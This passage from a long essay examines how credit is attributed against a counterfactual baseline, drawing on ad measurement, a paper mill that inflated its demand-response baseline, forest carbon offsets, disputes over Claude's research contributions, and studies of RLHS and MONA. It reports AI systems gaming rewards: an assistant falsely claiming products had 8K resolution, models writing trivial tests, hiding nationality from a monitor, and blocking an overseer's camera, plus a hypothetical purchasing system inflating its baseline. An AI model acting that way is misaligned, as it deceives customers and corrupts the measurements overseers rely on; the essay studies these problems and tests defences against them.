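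The researchers, who work at TikTok, use occasional experiments to correct the daily attribution figures. They train a model to predict the measured effect from data available every day, then scale the credit down to match the prediction. In the same eight comparisons, the corrected figures ranged from 7% too low to 10% too high. They tested each version of the model only on later experiments, so it couldn't reproduce results it had been trained on.

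One of their rules for choosing the model's inputs would be useful to the hospitals. The inputs should track the number of people who would have joined without ads, but not change automatically when someone changes a campaign, a budget or the attribution rules. Otherwise, changing the ads could also move the baseline. The correction still depends on new experiments, because a product launch or market shift can break the link between the inputs and the true effect.

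After TikTok began setting budgets with the corrected figures, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. This is a before-and-after comparison in which no markets kept the old figures, so other changes may have contributed.

*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) applies a similar idea across companies. It trains a model on 2,226 randomised ad experiments at Meta and uses it to predict the effect of campaigns that were not run as experiments. Among campaigns it had not seen, the model explained 88% of the variation in sales gained per dollar, compared with 19% for last-click credit. Ordinary attribution data can therefore be useful when there are enough experiments to calibrate them. But the model's inputs include measures such as last-click sales, and its accuracy was measured on campaigns that nobody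 had designed to score well on it. If Meta's advertisers started paying their agencies based on the model's predictions, the agencies would have a reason to raise those inputs, which might then no longer predict a campaign's effect as well.

*Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025), which describes Amazon's own system, notes that randomised trials are unbiased but can be too imprecise to settle whether a campaign worked.

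 They also measure the effect of a whole campaign, whereas an advertiser may want to know which of its ads worked.

Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, describes people who discover a product through an ad on a social network but buy it from a large marketplace they trust more. If 30% of buyers do this and the marketplace shares no data, the network's ad gets credit for only 70% of the sales it caused. Advertisers then spend too little on it, only 49% of what they should in Konitzer's model when returns diminish at a moderate rate (an exponent of 0.5). Konitzer works for a company that sells measurement tools and offers no data on how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible. A hospital system that made other departments more efficient could lose credit in the same way if the committee looked only at the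 purchasing budget.

### A paper mill that raised its own baseline

Some schemes pay people for something that doesn't happen, such as electricity they don't use. Nobody can meter unused electricity, so the payment depends on an estimate:

payment = price × (baseline − actual use)

Grid operators use this formula in demand response, which pays customers to cut their electricity use when power is scarce or expensive. The operator usually estimates the baseline from the customer's use on earlier days. A customer can therefore earn more either by using more power on those earlier days or by using less when the operator pays for cuts.

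The paper mill in Rumford, Maine, normally generated most of its own electricity. In 2007 it joined a demand-response programme run by New England's grid operator. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the mill turned its generator down while the operator was setting the baseline and bought the missing power from the grid. It then turned the generator back up and collected payments for the fall in its purchases.

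Suppose such a mill normally buys 10 megawatts from the grid but buys 50 during the baseline days. When it goes back to 10, the operator sees a reduction of 40 megawatts, although the mill is doing what it did before it joined. The programme's rules also kept the inflated baseline in place, because days on which the operator accepted the mill's offer to cut back did not count towards a new baseline. The mill could get its offers accepted day after day by asking for the lowest permitted price.

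In 2013 the mill's owner agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and give up about $2.8 million in payments, without admitting or denying a violation. A consultancy that had advised the mill fought FERC's findings in court. According to FERC, the gaming was deliberate, but software that managed the mill's power and learned from the payments might have found the same schedule by trial and error.

The operator's meter readings were accurate throughout, but they showed only how much power the mill took from the grid, not why it was taking more than usual. Investigators needed the generator's records, and the legal power to demand them, to establish the reason. The case would have been much harder to prove if the extra use had an ordinary business explanation, such as running another machine.

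### Forests that might have been cut down

Forest carbon projects must estimate a baseline over a much longer period. A project protects an area of forest and earns one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it keeps out of the atmosphere. Companies buy the credits to offset their emissions. The number of credits depends on a forecast of how much forest would have been lost without the project. For many projects, the developer prepared this forecast under the rules of a certifier such as Verra, and it could remain in use for ten years.

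West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, checked the deforestation forecasts of 12 projects. For each project, they combined unprotected areas into a comparison that had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. The official baselines consistently predicted more deforestation than later occurred in the comparison areas, partly because deforestation fell across the Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years. The projects got credit for some of that fall, much as the purchasing system might get credit for cheaper gloves.

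*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 26 projects in six countries, found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen of the projects had published enough information to compare their credits with the estimated reductions. These 18 were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers estimated that only 5.4 million, or about 6%, corresponded to real reductions.

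*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022) matched 40 projects with similar unprotected forest and found that deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects during their first five years. Both findings can be true, because a project can reduce deforestation and still get too much credit. Suppose a baseline predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares a year, similar unprotected forest loses 200, and the project loses 106. The project has cut deforestation by 47%, which saves 94 hectares a year, but it gets credit for 894.

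The projects' defenders argue that the comparison areas are wrong. Verra objected that the method used by West and colleagues misses local threats, such as a planned road or a group of settlers. Mitchard and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, also criticised the satellite data and the calculations. Some of them work for forest carbon companies, but their objections may still be valid, because a forest can face a threat that isn't evident from its past or from neighbouring areas. Still, such threats would have to be common and very large to explain a gap between 89 million and 5.4 million.

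A high baseline isn't proof of dishonesty either. A developer may sincerely expect the worst for a forest it wants to protect, and developers with modest forecasts earn fewer credits and may never start a project. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear case of selection. California compared the carbon in a project's forest with a regional average, and some regions mix very different types of forest. Suppose half of a region naturally holds 150 tonnes per hectare and the other half holds 50, for an average of 100. An owner in the dense half can earn credits for 50 tonnes per hectare without changing anything, while an owner in the sparse half has little reason to join. The scheme therefore tends to attract forests that were already above the average, even when the average is accurate. Badgley and colleagues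 estimated that 29% of the credits they analysed, worth about 410 million dollars, did not reflect real climate benefits.

Developers knew more about local conditions than the certifier did and had considerable influence over the forecasts. Outsiders could check the forecasts because the projects published their boundaries and baselines, satellites recorded forest loss inside and outside those boundaries, and enough similar forest remained unprotected for comparison. In 2023 Verra adopted new rules that base forecasts on data for a whole region instead of leaving them to each developer. This makes it harder for a developer to choose a convenient comparison, although owners can still choose which forests to enroll, as happened in California.

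### Where the comparison with an AI system breaks down

Of these cases, the automated bidders are the most similar to the hospitals' purchasing system, because they are software that learns from credit. They show that a learning system can collect a lot of undeserved credit without planning to. But a bidder only chooses who sees an ad and how much to pay. It doesn't report on its own results or answer the finance committee's questions, so its record can't be used to judge how persuasive an AI system's explanations would be.

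The executives and the mill's managers wanted money and had reason to fear losing their jobs or going to court. A purchasing system may not respond to these incentives, but its vendor does, so penalties could still work, though only if the vendor can see and correct what the system is doing. Vikander's argument for paying for luck depends on a chief executive who might leave, which has no obvious equivalent for software.

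Each error was also discovered through evidence that the credited party did not fully control: a world oil price, regional sales, a generator's records, and satellite images. The hospitals would have their invoices and public price indices, but the purchasing system would keep the records of quotes and refusals. The committee would then be in the same position as the grid operator, which had accurate meter readings but could not see what happened behind the meter.

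These cases can't show how common such gaming is. Researchers chose oil companies because luck is easy to measure there, and regulators can only prosecute schemes that they notice. Settings with no outside measure of luck produce few studies and few prosecutions, even if people collect a lot of undeserved credit in them. The cases also don't isolate the effect of delay, since ads, executive pay and forests differ in many other ways. However, eBay could settle most of its question in about two months, while researchers still disagree about forests after more than a decade of satellite images.

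## Disputes over what deployed AI systems contributed

Researchers could measure the effect of eBay's ads by comparing regions with and without them, and the effect of the forest projects by comparing protected forests with unprotected ones. Companies that use AI systems for research and programming seldom have such a comparison, and people already disagree about what those systems contributed. None of these disputes provides evidence of a model steering attribution. A company claimed credit on Claude's behalf for finding a family of enzymes, and programmers estimated for themselves how much AI tools had sped them up. A model made the judgements only in an index of research automation, and a company designed the method and published the result.

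### Who discovered the enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. They sit beside an array of repeated DNA sequences that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

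According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the scientists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates, which the company narrowed to 20. One agent noticed the repeats. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

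Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022, that a 2023 patent filing covers them and names him as a co-inventor, and that his group had not yet published. The group had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and in doing so Mestre gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes.

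Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic had already acknowledged that earlier research identified the enzyme. Anthropic had claimed credit only for the pattern around it. Mestre says his group had found that pattern too, more than a year earlier.

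Even if Anthropic's account is right in every detail and Claude found the system without help, the size of its contribution depends on who would otherwise have done the work. Anthropic's own biologists, searching by hand, would have needed weeks or months longer and might have missed the repeats. If nobody at Anthropic had looked, the Copenhagen group would presumably have published its manuscript at some point. If that had taken another six months, Claude's contribution was that science learned six months earlier of a system whose function nobody has yet established.

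Mestre's suspicion raises another counterfactual question, about what Claude would have found if he had never used it. He says he can't be sure that his work guided the search, and NDTV reports that there is no established evidence that it did. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the odd repeats, and they link this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that Claude noticed the pattern during the session, but weaker evidence about why Claude thought this family was worth a closer look, because a session transcript contains nothing about training. Rerunning the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts would help, but an older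 model would also be less capable, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

The Copenhagen group's record doesn't clearly show how biology would have progressed without Claude either. Mestre found the enzymes a year before Anthropic released its first Claude model, but much of the later work used Claude. If the two groups did find the pattern independently, the discovery would still have been made if either group had been absent, just as the overpayment and the influenza winter were each enough to trigger the fine. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first in such cases. That convention determines who gets the reward, and it favours a company that can post a report within months of starting over a doctoral student who is still writing up.

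### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

Six days before the enzyme announcement, Anthropic had published a much broader claim. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the two levels that matter most here:

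- At AL3, AI "collaborates": it does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August it was at least collaborating on over 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

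To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Anthropic's models were therefore rating the contribution of Anthropic's models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

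Models have favoured their own actions in laboratory tests, but that doesn't show that these ratings are too high. Even an impartial rater could give an agent too much credit, because the agent's work leaves a complete log, while a researcher who thinks of the right experiment over lunch may leave only one line in Slack. Human ratings of a random sample would reveal a rater's favouritism, but the human raters would be working from the same incomplete records unless they also interviewed the people involved.

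The rise from under 1% to 26% also depends on the scale's threshold for saying that Claude "leads" a task. Suppose the threshold is 70% of the work, and Claude does 60% of every task in February and 75% in August. The index would jump from 0% to 100% although Claude's part in each task had grown by only a quarter. With over 90% of the work already at AL3 or above by August, a modest improvement could move many tasks past the threshold. Real improvements could also leave the index unchanged if no task crossed it.

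### From a share of work to an effect on progress

Days after the index came out, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration of progress attributable to AI. This is compatible with the index's rise of more than 26-fold in six months, because the index records who did the work, while the system card's finding is about how much slower progress would have been without AI.

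Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, with its tasks done one after another, and Claude now leads the tasks that took 26 of those days. If Claude takes as long as people did, the project still takes 100 days. If it finishes those tasks instantly, the project takes 74 days, a speedup of 1.35. If it also shortens another 64 days of shared work by a third, the project takes about 53 days, a speedup of 1.9. The index would be 26% in all three cases.

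Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that nobody has sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest, so an AI system's share of the work can overstate its effect on progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic met this limit when Claude produced more code and the people reviewing it became the bottleneck. The share can also far understate the effect, as it would if Claude led 1% of the tasks and one of them produced a training method that halved the cost of a model.

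When Anthropic published an earlier report on AI-assisted research in June, Tom's Hardware pointed out that it did not separate AI's contribution from those of computing power, data and human researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since attempted to separate them. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees for about eleven weeks. They found that the company's models had gained on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase.

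Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and says METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without that help the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. The calculation is rough, and at the upper end of METR's range AI's own multiplier would be above 2. It also leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, which is part of the baseline.

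The baseline matters here as much as it did for the hospitals. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The choice of models matters too. METR's figure is higher than the speedup of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, because METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the Opus 5.5 card's estimate at 1.5 or more. It adds that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in the spring and otherwise no change of pace.

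Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

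Anthropic had a reason to make Claude's contribution look larger, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reason to make it look smaller, because its safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration of research. METR concluded that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, but that isn't evidence of intent, since the report relied on the same ambiguous data.

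### Programmers who thought they were faster

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR's own earlier work also gave it reason for caution.

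In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

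In METR's trial, a typical programmer spent 119 minutes on a job that would have taken 100 without AI, and thought the tools had saved 20% of the time. The programmers had done the work themselves within a few hours, and outside factors such as market prices or a bad flu season didn't complicate their judgment. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, and METR could estimate this only because tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without the tools. The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge whether an AI tool helps or hinders them. It is poor evidence about whether the tools of late 2026 slow anyone down, because it covered a small group using early-2025 tools on code they already knew thoroughly.

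METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR did not trust these estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

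Such choices keep the tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she withholds three of the five that AI speeds up, only two of the seven tasks left in the trial benefit from AI, and the measured saving is 14%. METR thought the real speedup was probably larger than it had measured, and began redesigning the experiment.

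The tools' popularity had thus made their effect harder to measure. As with the purchasing system whose contracts only it could manage, the evaluator can no longer see what happens without AI. But here the programmers preferred not to go back to working without AI, and no tool had done anything to bring that about.

### From code to downloads

Time per task is only an indirect measure of software's value to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI coding tools had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan summarised their research in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

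AI's share of the credit depends on where someone measures it. If activity rises from 100 to 280 units, AI has added 180 of the 280.

| What the evaluator counts | Rise with AI | Part of the new total that AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | up to 180% | up to 64% |
| Releases | 30% | 23% |
| Downloads | no matching rise | 0% if downloads stayed flat |

A vendor could advertise the first row and a sceptic could quote the last, and both would be accurate. Anthropic's figures shrink similarly, from employees who feel 12 times as productive to models that improve about twice as fast, with AI accounting for only part of that speedup. But these figures measure different things in different units, so the drop from 12 to 2 has no exact meaning.

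Several things could explain why the gains shrink between code and downloads, and they have different implications for what AI contributed. Programmers may be producing code that never passes review, in which case much of the extra activity was worth little. They may be releasing programs that few people want. Or users may have limited time for new software, so that better programs take downloads from worse ones without raising the total. Users would then be better off even though the last row showed no gain. Downloads also take time to build up, so a program released this summer may gain its users next year.

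The hospitals' committee would face the same choice of measure. Suppose the purchasing system collects nearly three times as many quotes as the old staff did and signs 30% more contracts, but the three-year bill hardly changes. The number of quotes is available every week and contains little noise, but the committee cares about the bill. A flat bill doesn't prove that the extra contracts were useless, because price changes could easily hide a real saving.

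## Tests of ways to make attribution harder to steer

In the disputes over Claude and coding tools, each side could choose a comparison that suited it. Several research teams have tested ways of judging AI systems that might make this harder. They changed when the evaluator gives feedback, rewarded plans instead of results, or replayed past events with different decisions. Institutional safeguards, such as withholding the system at random, have been used for longer outside AI, but for AI systems that work for years they are mostly still proposals.

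### Feedback after the consequences

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat hasn't used the product yet, so her rating reflects how well she expects it to work. The assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a training method that shows evaluators simulated consequences before asking for their feedback.

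In the main test, a customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. She needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the assistant can see which products have it. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. If she buys a product with the feature, her score is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price she paid. For example, if she pays $1,800 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,500, she scores 0.83.

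A large language model played both the customer and the evaluator. It compared two chats either as soon as they ended (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the chosen product met the customer's need (hindsight). The researchers used these comparisons to train a smaller model as the assistant, with either an online method, in which the assistant keeps producing new answers during training, or an offline method, which uses a fixed set of answers. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

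| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Online | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Offline | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the assistant earned almost perfect ratings even though customers would have done better to buy nothing. It learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The online method, which let the assistant adapt to the ratings as it went along, did more harm.

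Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, half using each. Participants rated the assistant after choosing, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met their requirement.

| Result in the human study | Immediate-feedback assistant | Hindsight assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
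| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that the problem is hard to notice, because people liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. Although the participants were following requirements set by the researchers, and a model had supplied all the training feedback, the difference in outcomes is large.

The method relies on keeping the simulated consequences separate from what the assistant told the customer. The simulator can make errors, as long as the assistant's words can't change those errors. Online training still achieved a true score of 0.12 when the simulator was the small assistant model itself. In a hospital deployment, this separation would fail if the simulator learned suppliers' prices from the purchasing system's own record of quotes.

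### Clean outcomes and disputed ones

This is the strongest evidence so far that judging an AI system over a longer horizon can reduce manipulation. But a television's resolution doesn't depend on markets, other people or luck. It was the same before the chat began, so the customer can check it and learn whether the assistant told her the truth, without anyone having to estimate a baseline.

The finance committee would still need one after three years. Waiting would stop the system from gaining from an overconfident forecast in January, but not from claiming credit for falling prices, blaming a supplier for its own late order, or exaggerating the cost without AI. Those methods work even when the evaluator already knows the result. People also rate the same decision more highly after a lucky result, so showing the committee more outcomes could make it reward luck more.

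Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight brings an evaluator's comparison closer to one based on the whole future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 in each period and each later period counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the rewards that arrive after N periods can change the comparison by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, this is 9 with no hindsight, 2.5 with twelve periods of hindsight and 0.2 with thirty-six. The bound covers only the consequences that the evaluator hasn't seen yet. An influenza winter within the thirty-six periods still counts for or against whichever system was in charge. A real committee sees only one winter, so it can't average over many as a simulation can. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in long processes with many stages.

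### Approving the plan

Under process supervision, the committee would reward each purchasing plan and ignore the three-year bill. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the AI research organisation Ought, argue for this approach in general. They want developers to build AI systems from steps that people understand and can check separately.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's main practical argument is that results are hard or impossible to collect for many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or deciding public policy. People already trust some plans without having seen similar ones succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the order in which it would unfold. Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that training gives a system no incentive to corrupt the measurement of an outcome if it isn't rewarded for that outcome. Such corruption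 could become catastrophic as AI systems become more capable.

They apply this to an AI system that advises a business. Training on results would favour decisions that looked good in hindsight, while process supervision would favour decisions that a person, helped by AI tools, judged good beforehand. A compromise would use predicted long-term results only to choose between options that looked about equally good in advance. For the hospitals, the committee could rule out any glove contract it didn't understand and use a cost forecast to choose among the rest.

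Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its final result almost always produces better scores on that result. Image recognition and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end training. One reader objected that the owners of a process-based system would face strong pressure to train it end to end too. The reader added that modular systems are more likely to survive because several products can share the cost of training a part. The hospitals would face this pressure as soon as a rival vendor advertised a larger three-year saving.

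### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. They were concerned about reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the early action because it includes later rewards in that action's value. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces them with an overseer's judgement:

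- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

Suppose the purchasing system could buy at inflated prices for a month, which would cost an extra $1 million but raise the committee's baseline and bring $3 million in undeserved credit afterwards. Ordinary training would value this at +$2 million. Under MONA, a committee that saw no benefit in paying more would add no reward, so the action would be worth −$1 million. The committee wouldn't need to detect the trick, as long as it didn't mistake the high prices for a good idea.

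The researchers tested MONA in three settings, using the same step-by-step rewards for MONA and ordinary training. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but none for covering the whole task. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and then code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. This resembles shaping the counterfactual, because the model set the standard for its own later work.

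In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model still conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality changed the ordinary model's decisions but not the MONA model's. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

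The monitor's penalty probably didn't teach the ordinary model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

In the third setting, a simple grid, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box, but the agent could block the camera's view and push in two. An agent with a long enough planning horizon learned to do this, but a fully short-sighted one didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, they could still find a horizon at which the agent did the task without cheating, but that horizon had to be longer.

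### What the overseer can't foresee

Under MONA, the system still has a reason to oversell its plans, because the overseer's approval is now the reward. If the purchasing system persuaded the committee that a month of inflated prices was a clever market test worth 1.5 million, the trick would be rewarded again. Farquhar and colleagues think a single misleading step is easier to catch than a scheme spread over many steps, and they recommend keeping each step small enough for people to evaluate.

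They also warn against using real or simulated results to decide what to approve. In another loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and they used its result as the approval for the rewritten text. The cheating returned because the model learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy.

This is one of their objections to hindsight methods like RLHS, but the two findings are compatible. The shopping experiment rewarded what the customer wanted, a product with the right feature, while the loan experiment rewarded decisions that used nationality, which the designers did not want. Seeing consequences helps when the evaluator measures the right thing, but a system that can foresee consequences will exploit a wrong measurement. The committee's credited saving is a wrong measurement whenever the baseline is wrong.

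MONA also prevents good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that expert players took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that Go has a perfectly reliable measure of winning and few real tasks do. When the measure is less reliable, a baffling strategy that earns a high reward may be brilliant or may have exploited an error in the measure.

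How much this caution costs depends on how much the bad plans would lose. Suppose nine in ten baffling purchasing plans would each save 1 million dollars and the tenth would lose 20 million. Refusing them all saves an average of 1.1 million dollars per plan. If the tenth would lose only 5 million, refusing them all costs an average of 0.4 million per plan. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because they thought developers could still find and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

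The overseer only has to be able to judge that the plan would help, not invent it or carry it out. The committee could also hire experts or open a prediction market, in which traders bet on how a plan will turn out. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders might notice a hidden trick and bet that it would succeed, and the overseer would then approve the plan without knowing why the market price was high. A market on the saving that the committee *credits* would have this problem, but there would be less room for it if traders bet on an outside measure, such as the price per box of gloves.

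For the hospitals, MONA would work best against manipulation that the system prepares in advance, like the inflated baseline. It would also remove the reward for claiming credit for luck or shifting blame after the fact, as long as the three-year result had no influence on training. If the vendor used that result to decide which version to keep, versions that explained their results persuasively would have an advantage again. MONA also wouldn't stop a model from pursuing undeserved credit because of goals it acquired elsewhere.

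### How much a final result can teach

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that a single result at the end can carry enough information for a system to learn from, although supporters of process supervision have often argued otherwise. In the paper's setting, a developer has a fixed set of past histories, knows only the total reward of each, and looks for the step rewards that best explain the totals.

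Suppose the purchasing system chooses supplier A or B in January and road or sea freight in February. Three hospital groups record these savings:

| January | February | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | Road | 5 million |
| Supplier A | Sea | 7 million |
| Supplier B | Road | 6 million |

If the savings from the two choices add up, sea freight saves 2 million more than road, and supplier B saves 1 million more than supplier A. Supplier B with sea freight should therefore save 8 million, although no group has tried this combination.

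The theorem extends this to H steps. With n histories, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to

H³ᐟ² × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here M is the number of candidate reward rules, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and C measures how well the histories cover the choices that the policy would make. C depends on coverage of individual choices rather than whole sequences. With two options a month for 36 months, there are about 69 billion possible sequences, but C would be only 2 if past buyers chose at random and earlier choices didn't affect later options.

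Learning from totals is therefore no harder than learning from step rewards "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but those factors can be large. By this bound, reaching the same accuracy with 36 steps instead of 12 takes 27 times as many histories.

The result also requires independent histories, candidate reward rules that include the true one, and past data that include the choices a new policy would make. Histories from hospital groups that all buy during the same fall in prices aren't independent. If nobody recorded the price level, the developer could also mistake its effect for that of a purchasing decision.

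An agent that has to choose what to try next can need far more trials to learn from a total reward than from a reward after each step, even when the task is short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals under broadly similar conditions. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that affect the reward. With a reward after each step, known methods need a number of trials that grows only with the square of the number of features.

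Both papers assume that the reported total is accurate on average and that the agent can't influence its measurement. They weaken the argument that developers need process supervision because results contain too little information, but they don't address the argument that agents will game the results.

### Replaying from a saved position

A simulator can supply the missing counterfactual. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that does this for Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build civilisations over many turns. The system saves the game at some position, plays it forward to the end several times, and averages the final scores to estimate what the position was worth. To find out what a decision contributed, one can play forward from the same saved position with and without it.

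The visible score during the game is a poor substitute. Among pairs of Freeciv positions with clearly different futures, the one with the higher current score did worse in the end 26% of the time. The rate was 55% in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last tenth. Building settlers and libraries lowers a player's score at first and raises it later, so a player who neglects them scores higher for a while.

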